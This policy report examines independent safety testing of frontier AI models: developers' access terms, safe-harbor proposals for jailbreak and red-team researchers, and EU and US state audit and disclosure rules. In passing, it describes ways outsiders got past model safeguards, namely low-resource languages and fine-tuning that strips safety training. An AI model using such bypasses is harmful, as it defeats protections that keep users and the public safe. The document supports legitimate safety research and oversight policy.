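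Politics sometimes affects testing through access terms. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American testers but not to AISI, so access seems to have depended on the tester's country. But access can't explain why CAISI, which focuses on Chinese models, has reported on DeepSeek and not Mistral, because Mistral's weights are just as available. DeepSeek's greater prominence may explain part of the difference, and CAISI's mandate to examine "adversary" systems probably explains much of the rest.

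The explanation about safety-minded developers is the hardest to separate from access. In the Future of Life Institute's July grades for safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, and no other company got above a D. The same four companies had named testers before release and took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. Between the two editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth overall and acquired eight testers, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and went from some reported testers to none. Outside testing counts toward the overall ranking, so these changes in rank aren't fully independent of it.

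A concern for safety may well cause both generous terms and frequent testing, but the terms still matter. If Mistral's managers became deeply worried about safety but gave nobody early access to a closed model, no outsider could test it before its release. Their attitude can affect this kind of testing only by changing the access they give. Adopting the same terms elsewhere may not lead to the same testing, though, because a reluctant developer may answer questions slowly or share less than it could.

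Unpublished tests affect how large the gaps look. OpenAI told the institute that evaluators can publish freely if they test the public version of a model after release, but need approval to publish results from before release. METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor very relevant. Readers trying to compare developers may therefore miss differences that METR noticed.

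### Necessary, but not sufficient

Testing requires access almost by definition, and Muse Spark's lack of a public API was probably enough to keep it off all four benchmark sets in the index. But access doesn't guarantee testing. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but didn't test it directly, could download Llama but didn't measure it, and had free tokens from xAI but didn't write a report.

The third premise therefore holds best for benchmark teams. They run the same questions on every model they can reach, so a model without an access route gets no score. An evaluator like METR chooses a few models for its own reasons, and easier access only makes some choices more likely. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers avoiding riskier methods, which suggests that terms also affect individual academics, but their sample can't show how many.

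Open weights seem to lead to broad testing after release but little before it. The July index includes three developers whose flagship models had public weights (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral) and six whose flagships were closed.

| | Public weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Named testers before release | 0 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| Score on at least one benchmark set | 3 of 3 | 5 of 6 |

Nine developers are too few for a reliable comparison, and developers can allow early testing even when they plan to publish a model's weights. Z.ai says a Chinese state institute tested GLM-4.6 early. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. Developers that plan to publish their weights have a particularly good reason to allow early testing, because they can't recall the weights later.

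Neither public weights nor a public API helps outsiders catch problems that arise while a developer is still training a model or using it internally.

The three cases suggest that access terms cause some of the gaps in testing. Access terms probably caused Muse Spark's missing benchmark scores, and they determine who can test any model before its release. They don't explain why METR stopped reporting on Chinese models or why CAISI concentrates on those models. The gap between OpenAI and xAI in METR's reports could come from different access terms, xAI's level of willingness, or METR's own choice, and the evidence fits each explanation about equally well.

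### What data would settle it

The most useful data would compare test coverage before and after a developer changed its terms. Researchers would fix a list of tests in advance and count the results for perhaps a year on either side of the change. They would do the same for developers whose terms didn't change, because testing may be growing or shrinking everywhere. Muse Spark's API launch is a convenient case, since the benchmark teams already publish their scores. Meta has released several newer versions since July, so researchers should count results for any current Muse model rather than wait for a score for the original.

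A change in one company's access terms could still coincide with something else, as Meta's did. A study would need several changes, some that expand access and some that restrict it, such as one developer closing its weights, another opening an API, and a third dropping an exemption for researchers.

If evaluators and developers published who asked for access, what they asked for and what the developer refused, readers could tell whether METR had ever sought a partnership with xAI. Transluce has promised to report this for its pilot at OpenAI. AISI and CAISI could publish how many of each developer's models they have tested without releasing any results, which would show how much of the apparent gap in testing comes from tests that were kept private.

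A developer whose researcher program had more qualified applicants than places could also run an experiment, choosing among them by lottery and comparing how many people in each group published a safety test within a year. If 30% of those without a place and 50% of those with one would publish, a study with about 93 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The lottery would measure the effect of access on people who had already applied, but not on anyone the terms had discouraged from applying.

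## Safe harbor for good-faith safety research

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules. It could bring back some researchers whom access terms discourage from testing. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise voluntarily not to sue such researchers or suspend their accounts. Several of them also released an open letter in support, which they explained in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

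### What each side would promise

The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue, or threaten to sue, researchers who comply with the company's disclosure policy. The company would make four commitments:

- It makes no claim under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the ban on breaking technical locks on copyrighted works.
- It treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws, so it can't call the research hacking.
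- It waives any of its terms that would forbid the research, but only for research under the policy.
- If somebody else sues the researcher, it takes steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. The company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and it may not limit research because the results could hurt its interests. It also offers an access program with independent and timely review of proposals. Software could still suspend a researcher by mistake, but the company provides a transparent appeal for any suspension and restores the account if the research turns out to have been in good faith.

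Both promises cover any behavior of a released system, including output that the usage policy forbids. In return, researchers accept duties that they would already have under most policies for security research:

- They test only the systems that the policy covers.
- They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would be illegal.
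- They don't disrupt systems, destroy data or harm other users.
- They leave other people's data alone. If a test exposes any, they stop, report it immediately and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition of the legal safe harbor to be that the company does not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. Researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct afterward, in court if necessary. In disputes about accounts, the company would make the initial decision, and an independent reviewer would ideally hear appeals.

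A company's safe-harbor promise binds only that company, so prosecutors could still bring criminal charges. In some places it is a crime to knowingly generate certain images, even for a test. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, said this language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Longpre and colleagues think governments may have to write protection from criminal charges into law.

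### The security model and its limits

The proposal copies an arrangement that already works for software security researchers. A researcher who finds a way to read other customers' files confirms the flaw, tells the company, gives it time to fix the problem and then publishes. Many companies promise not to sue anyone who does this. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over good-faith violations of its bounty policy, and gives researchers a limited exemption from its site policies.

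Safe harbor promises usually apply only to research on security flaws. IBM's safe harbor policy (2025) defines good-faith research as testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a toxin may therefore have no protection, because the explanation doesn't give anyone unauthorized access to a computer. She would be much more likely to be protected if she had used the same trick to make the chatbot reveal another customer's files.

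OpenAI left model safety issues out of the bug bounty it launched in 2023 because they "are not individual, discrete bugs", according to program rules quoted by TechTarget. A programmer can often close a software hole with one patch, but a developer that trains a model to refuse one wording of a request may find that another wording still works. This difficulty is a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but a weak reason to leave testers unprotected, since a company can decide not to sue or suspend someone without fixing anything.

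The difference does make disclosure harder. A 90-day delay is sensible if the company can use the time to fix the flaw, but a jailbreak may never have a complete fix. It may also work on models from several companies, each with its own reporting rules. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether to warn companies before publishing and whether to publish the prompts themselves. A fixed period would at least prevent one slow company from delaying publication forever, though some prompts may be too dangerous to ever publish.

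### The argument for protection

The case for a safe harbor depends on five premises:

1. People whom the developer didn't choose find important flaws in released models.
2. Developers' terms forbid many of the tests that reveal those flaws, and allow developers to suspend or sue the testers.
3. Some researchers avoid the tests for that reason.
4. A promise of protection would persuade many of them to run the tests.
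5. Developers can make the promise without helping attackers much.

The first premise is well supported. For example, outsiders found that people could get past GPT-4's safeguards by writing in languages with little training data, and that customers could remove a model's safety training through the developer's fine-tuning service. The usage policies establish the second premise.

The evidence for the third premise is weaker, because nobody has measured how many AI researchers avoid such tests. Longpre and colleagues cite social media, where more than 100 researchers said in 2023 that they had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit from its owner, Elon Musk. The comparison is imperfect, since they name no AI developer that has sued a safety researcher.

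Whether the fourth premise is true depends on what researchers fear. Suppose a researcher values a year's use of her account at ten times the value of one jailbreaking study. If she cares only about these two things, she will run the study only if she thinks the chance of losing the account for the year is below 10%. A promise not to sue doesn't change that chance. But if the company guaranteed to restore her account within 30 days, a suspension would cost her about a twelfth of the year:

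10 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.83 times the value of the study

The researcher would then gain from running the study even if she were certain to be suspended. A reliable appeal would help her far more than protection from a lawsuit she will probably never face.

Neither promise would address all of researchers' fears. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, Longpre suggested that researchers may also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test. A company can't credibly promise to disregard embarrassing research when it makes hiring decisions.

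### Could attackers claim protection?

Developers' most obvious objection to the fifth premise is that criminals would call themselves researchers. This is a weak objection to the legal promise, which protects only people who obeyed the law and the disclosure rules. The company could still sue someone who sold a jailbreak or used it for fraud.

The objection is more serious for accounts. A company can judge a tester's conduct afterward, but by then the model may already have explained how to make a weapon. The company could reduce this danger by continuing to filter out dangerous answers for everyone, without closing the accounts of people who ask for them. Researchers would then test the product with the same filters that attackers face, as a study of public safeguards requires.

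Developers also can't reliably tell researchers from attackers while a test is under way. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a month for attempted jailbreaks, and 100 of them belong to researchers. Software that correctly identifies 90% of the researchers but misidentifies 5% of everyone else as researchers would exempt 90 researchers and 495 other people. About 85% of the exempted accounts would belong to people with no right to protection.

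Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register in advance. If all 100 researchers had registered, and one in 1,000 of the others had registered falsely, the company would check about 110 registered accounts by hand instead of sorting 10,000 by software.

Take the university researcher with 200 dangerous requests, each in 20 rewordings. Before she starts, she submits her name, API key, university affiliation, research topics and timeline, and lists the sensitive subjects that she will ask about. When the company's software flags her account, staff look up her registration and check three things:

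- whether she belongs to a recognized research institution
- whether her prompts match the topics and dates she registered
- whether there is any evidence that she has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw without warning the company

If she passes but the company is still worried, it can suspend her account and explain its reasons to her supervisor or university. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who uses published criteria and decides within a set time, such as 30 days. This would give her much less reason to borrow a colleague's account.

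Registration also has drawbacks for the researcher. The company learns what she plans to test, and could fix the weakness she is looking for or watch her more closely than other users. Affiliation is also a poor measure of good faith. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, might not have qualified, whereas the legal promise would protect anyone who followed the rules.

Universities, government bodies or nonprofits, rather than the company, could choose which of their own researchers get access. They would give those researchers API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues propose a trial through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers computing resources from AI companies and others.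 They admit that the arrangement would achieve little if companies accepted only a few partners or excluded their critics.

### A promise that a company can withdraw

A company can withdraw a voluntary safe harbor at any time, so a doctoral student planning three years of work can't rely on one. OpenAI, for example, has dropped the exemptions for safety research that its usage policy contained in January 2024.

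A company can make its promise more dependable by agreeing not to withdraw it for work already done. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* says that the version in force when a researcher reports a flaw continues to apply to that flaw. This protects finished work but not the rest of a long project.

A law would be harder to withdraw than a company's policy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) points out that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but hasn't done the same for AI safety researchers. In its 2025 brief, Stanford HAI called a safe harbor a top priority for policymakers. But passing a law would take longer than changing a policy page, which a company could do today.

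### HackerOne's standard text

On January 20, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, the nearest thing to an industry standard. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to give it limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if somebody else makes a claim against them. These commitments are close to those in the 2024 legal proposal.

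HackerOne's safe harbor text covers model behavior, including unintended outputs and attempts to bypass safeguards. Under its terms, a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it can't remove protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should consult best practices and standards. HackerOne doesn't name anyone to decide if they still disagree, which leaves the researcher worse off than under the 2024 proposal for independent appeals.

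The protection is also limited to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and adopting it doesn't change which systems or problems a bounty program covers. xAI's HackerOne bounty, for instance, excludes model behavior. If xAI adopted the AI safe harbor without changing that exclusion, people who jailbreak Grok would probably gain nothing.

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any company that has adopted the AI version. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over their own research programs.

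HackerOne sells bug bounties and AI red teaming, so it has a commercial interest in more testing. Still, companies can adopt its text instead of drafting their own. HackerOne says it follows the recommendations of Klyman and colleagues and of a 2025 paper on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

### What developers promise

Anthropic's policy, last updated in February 2025, promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into technical flaws in its websites and systems. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of prompts and answers. Anthropic asks people to email it about jailbreaks but doesn't extend this protection to the tests that uncover them.

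Even for security flaws, Anthropic decides who acted in good faith, though it generally presumes good faith if researchers follow its rules. It asks them to keep a flaw secret until it gives written notice, but sets no deadline for that notice. A researcher who had waited six months without receiving it would still risk losing her protection if she published, whereas under the 2024 proposal she could normally publish after about 90 days. The policy also doesn't promise to keep anyone's account open.

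OpenAI came closest to the proposal in early 2024, when it extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety. Its current position is less clear. On its disclosure page, OpenAI welcomes good-faith hackers and refers them to its bounty rules, but makes no promise about lawsuits or accounts. Its separate policy on software vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which OpenAI asks people to report elsewhere.

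When OpenAI's security bounty began, its rules included a safe harbor, which OpenAI would deny to anyone who used threats or extortion (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Researchers had to keep flaws confidential until OpenAI authorized publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. The safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 follows the security bounty's rules, with additions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. If those rules still contain the safe harbor, it probably also covers people who test whether an attacker can hijack a ChatGPT agent.

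OpenAI also accepts bounty reports of answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. If a researcher gets such an answer despite the ban on extracting protected reasoning, reporting it through the bounty gives her a better defense than posting it online.

The table compares these terms with the two model texts and with the terms that Longpre and colleagues recorded at Meta and Cohere in early 2024.

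| Text | Model behavior | Protection from lawsuits | Protection of accounts | Who judges good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | All behavior of released systems | Yes | Reasonable efforts, with appeal | Not the company alone |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor, 2026 | Yes, within the program's scope | Yes | Limited exemption from terms | Not the company alone |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | None | Yes, for security flaws | No promise | Anthropic |
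| OpenAI's safety bounty, 2026 | Harmful agent actions, but not general jailbreaks | Probably, under the bounty rules | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, early 2024 | Privacy and security flaws in Llama 2, such as leaks of training data | Yes, within that scope | No promise | Meta |
| Cohere, early 2024 | Stress tests and adversarial attacks | No explicit promise | Policy allowed the tests | Not stated |

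None of the four developers in the table explicitly promised both kinds of protection to someone who jailbreaks a model. Cohere came close in practice, because a researcher who follows its usage policy gives the company little reason to suspend or sue her.

The 2024 paper's text includes Google among companies with a safe harbor for security research, but its table shows none for Google. Account protection matters less for DeepSeek and Mistral because researchers can download their leading models.

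### The copyright exemption

American researchers have also asked the government for protection from one of the laws in the proposal, Section 1201. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from it, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Security researchers already have an exemption. In June 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another for research on bias in generative AI, and the request grew to cover research on AI "trustworthiness" more generally.

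In an August 2024 letter to the office, the Hacking Policy Council (2024), an advocacy group, supported the request and said researchers were likely to hold back because they lacked the legal protection that security researchers had. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, supported an exemption similar to the one for security research.

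Register Shira Perlmutter nevertheless recommended against the proposed exemption. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she accepted that trustworthy AI is important but concluded that companies' control of their online platforms, not Section 1201, caused the harm to researchers. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to address it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian of Congress adopted all of her recommendations.

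The Hacking Policy Council still welcomed part of the decision. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, it read the decision as confirming that common techniques for testing AI don't violate Section 1201. If that reading is right, researchers mostly didn't need the exemption they were denied. A court could still disagree, and the decision doesn't affect claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or for breach of contract.

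Perlmutter's reasoning also strengthens the case for the technical safe harbor. If companies' control over accounts is the main obstacle, a copyright exemption wouldn't remove it, because a company could still suspend a researcher who had broken no law.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets a December 7, 2026, deadline for first comments on ten classes of proposed exemptions. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, to respond, and any new exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on medical device repair, which needs further review, so the security research exemption should continue.

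### Who would gain from a safe harbor

A safe harbor would help most with cheap tests of public products, especially those that usage policies forbid. The 200-request study is cheap, so fear of losing an account may well be a bigger obstacle than money. Testers would still need funding for the 500-task software test, even if the company promised not to suspend them.

A safe harbor would probably deepen testing more than it would increase the number of models tested. Benchmark teams already test nearly every leading model after release without special protection. The additional work would come from people who now choose milder attacks or avoid subjects such as biological weapons. The number of models tested might not rise at all, even if researchers found many more serious flaws.

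A safe harbor would not have supplied Muse Spark's missing benchmark scores, because the model had no public API. Researchers would also still need private agreements to get a helpful-only version, an unreleased model or a company's internal records. A developer's promise to protect public testing doesn't oblige it to sign those agreements.

Uneven adoption could also create a new skew in which models get tested. HackerOne expects some researchers to favor companies that offer protection. If OpenAI adopted a full safe harbor and xAI didn't, a cautious graduate student would have good reason to jailbreak GPT-6.2 instead of Grok. OpenAI would then have more published flaws, and a reader who counted them might conclude that its models were less safe. Developers could avoid that penalty by adopting the same safe harbor at the same time.

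## Laws and standards that require outside access

A developer can decline to promise a safe harbor, or promise one and withdraw it later. A law leaves less choice, and since 2025 the European Union and three American states have adopted rules that deal with outside assessment of AI models. These rules and the newer voluntary pledges involve four separate duties:

- to disclose whether outsiders tested a model
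- to hire an auditor
- to give evaluators adequate access
- to let evaluators publish

A developer can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others. It can truthfully disclose that no outsider tested its model. It can hire an auditor who reads internal documents for a month but never prompts the model. Or it can give an evaluator a helpful-only model for four weeks and then forbid them to publish the results.

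| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Six signatories |
| Start | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | September 2026 |
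| Disclose outside testing | To the EU's AI Office | To the public | To the public | To the public | None reported |
| Hire an auditor | No, but outside evaluators test models | No | No | Every year | Auditor or evaluator |
| Give adequate access | Yes, to models | No | No | Yes, to documents | None reported |
| Let evaluators publish | Yes, after release | No | No | Developer publishes a redacted audit | None reported |
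| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

Under the state laws, a large frontier developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

### The European code

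The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The Act leaves open whether outsiders take part in the evaluations. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Code is stricter than the Act about outside participation.

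The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they looked for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, they must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

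The Code lists what an evaluation team may need, including activations, gradients, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. It suggests that 20 business days would be enough for most tests. But the deeper kinds of access apply only "as appropriate", which the Code doesn't define, so a developer could argue that an ordinary API was appropriate for its model. The three access levels that researchers proposed in January 2026 would make that argument easier to check.

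For models already on the market, signatories also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable ones, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and publish the criteria for choosing the evaluators. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

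No other rule in the table comes as close to a safe harbor, but the promise appears to protect only evaluators to whom the company has given this access. A student who jailbreaks a model through an ordinary account would probably still depend on the company's goodwill.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the chapter relevant to outside access. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can propose their own way of doing so.

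The early evidence doesn't suggest that signing the Code made much difference. Mistral and xAI both signed before releasing Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.1 in late 2025, yet the Future of Life Institute found no reported outside testing of either model before release. Meta hadn't signed, but it named eight outside testers for Muse Spark. Mistral and xAI may have used an exception, or told only the AI Office about their evaluators, since the Code doesn't require them to publish the full report. The Commission also could not fine anyone at the time.

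### The American state laws

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarize how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January.

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Apart from the audits, the three laws are very similar, according to DLA Piper (2026). New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

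The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers don't need a framework or an audit until January 1, 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. No developer has therefore had an audit under the law yet. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how one will work:

1. The developer chooses an auditor whose staff or contractors include experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not according to the result.
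2. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting rules, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls.
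4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

None of these steps requires the auditor to test a model. Suppose Alder, the invented developer that releases five major models a year, promises in its framework that outsiders will test each one for biological risks. If they test only four, the auditor reports a deviation, and Alder could face a penalty for breaking its own framework. If Birch writes that it will consider outside testing where appropriate and then commissions none, the auditor reports no deviation.

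The law could therefore encourage developers to promise less. It would still make existing promises more reliable, because a developer that had committed to outside testing couldn't quietly skip it for a release when testing was inconvenient. Developers that weaken a framework also have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days.

Under the Illinois law's definition, sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can arrange an early test without first having to publish its report on the model.

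An evaluator that a developer turns away can't enforce these requirements itself. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties under the Illinois law, which, like New York's, rules out private lawsuits, according to Wilson Sonsini. The state penalties are also small for the largest companies. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a first fine of $1 million would be 0.002% of revenue, while a 3% fine under the EU's AI Act could be $1.5 billion.

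### What companies promise in their frameworks

Audits against a company's own safety framework can only be as demanding as the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

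Two researchers scored each company on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and two others reviewed the scores. Each criterion had seven possible scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and the overall score was a weighted average. A commitment worded "we will" scored higher than one worded "we may consider". On some criteria, a company that didn't promise robust tests of its own could still get full marks by having outsiders do them.

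The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. SaferAI had helped G42, the Emirati company that came third, write its framework.

Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. The wording often left companies free to decide later. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. An Illinois auditor would have the same difficulty checking a promise to use outside testers "as appropriate".

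The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company could score well for promising outside audits and then choose an auditor without enough expertise or independence. The review also predates some changes, including Anthropic's replacement of its framework in February 2026.

Some of the companies with the least testing on record had no safety framework to grade. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had promised in Seoul to publish one but had not done so, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never made that promise.

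### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes the four layers of control described in the two-page accord. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it too. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

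The third layer could produce serious outside testing or very little. Its description seems to cover both an evaluator who spends weeks attacking a company's safeguards to see whether they work and an auditor who only confirms that the company has a procedure for testing them. The findings go to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that nobody audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, which could gain business from stricter rules on who may do them. The objection is still reasonable, and it also applies to the Illinois law, which requires auditors to be competent but names no body to accredit them.

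The federal government also has a framework, which Trump ordered in June, for voluntary reviews of advanced models. In August, the White House was about to brief companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta on the framework but wouldn't comment on whether it would publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A smaller developer left out of the briefing would have had to decide whether to volunteer without knowing the terms.

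Congress may replace some of these requirements. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives draft bill from June 2026, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. Illinois will let developers follow a federal rule instead of its own, but only if the federal rule requires audits that are at least roughly as strict.

### The AEF-1 standard

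The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind September's open letter on embedded evaluators, approaches the problem from the other side. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for the evaluators' own work. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, has published an account of how it applies each part:

- **Access and resources:** SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, and also asks for one without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received and says so if its access was inadequate.
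- **Conflicts of interest:** It may accept money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. It discloses the funding, and developers have no control over its research.
- **Autonomy:** SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its public report. The developer sees the report in advance and can point out confidential business information.
- **Methods and results:** It reports which tests it ran, with what settings, for how long and with what outcome.
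- **Sensitive information:** It withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property. Developers can't remove a result because it is unfavorable, and SecureBio tells readers if a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

These conditions cover access and publication, which the American laws mostly leave out. But the standard binds evaluators, and a developer that hasn't agreed to it can still refuse the conditions. For example, SecureBio can ask OpenAI for a model without safeguards, but if OpenAI refuses, SecureBio can only tell readers about the refusal or decline the work.

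Telling readers about poor access is usually better than refusing to test the model. If evaluators turned away every developer that offered poor access, those developers' models would have no published tests, and readers couldn't tell a developer with a bad record from one with no record.

### Effects on the skew

Disclosure rules will probably make gaps in outside testing easier to see without closing them. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved, so later editions of the Future of Life Institute's index should have fewer "none reported" entries for American companies.

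The European Code has the best chance of making independent testing less uneven, because it requires access to models and because xAI and Mistral have signed it. The accord could bring outside evaluators to xAI, the only one of its five signatories in the index that had no named testers in July. It does not cover Mistral or the Chinese developers. If all six signatories keep their commitments, the gap among American developers should shrink and the gap between them and other developers should grow, at least for testing before release.

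The thresholds in the state laws have a similar effect. A startup with $100 million in revenue is exempt even if its model is as capable as Google's. The exemption spares small companies a heavy burden, but a small company's open-weight model can do as much damage as a large one's. The 10²⁶ threshold measures computing power rather than ability, so a developer that trains models more efficiently may fall below it with a more dangerous model.

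The laws don't exempt foreign companies. Affiliates' revenue counts, so the laws would cover a laboratory owned by a large group such as Alibaba if its models used enough computing power. But Illinois would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the United States, and Illinois residents could still download the weights.

Developers also choose and pay their auditors, who may call a missing test a minor deviation to keep next year's contract. The ban on financial interests doesn't remove that incentive. The law also doesn't define the ban's scope, so it isn't clear whether free tokens from a developer, for example, would count.

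In 2021, New York City required employers to audit AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* reports that the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Illinois's law is broader, but its auditors also check compliance with rules, not whether the product is safe.

### Cost, security and too few evaluators

Cost is a weak objection to audits of the companies these laws cover. Research on auditing roughly estimates that a limited audit costs up to $600,000. That is 0.12% of revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold. For a company with $20 million in revenue it is 3%, which is a good argument for some kind of exemption for smaller companies.

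Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum, so that evaluators don't depend on the company they are assessing. Because the forum is the developers' own association, it would need to give someone else control over the grants to keep evaluators independent.

Security is a better objection, since outsiders could leak what they see. Illinois lawmakers added rules on proprietary information and auditors' qualifications after Anthropic and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The resulting limits on notes and copies protect the developer but make it harder for auditors to check their work or defend findings that the developer disputes.

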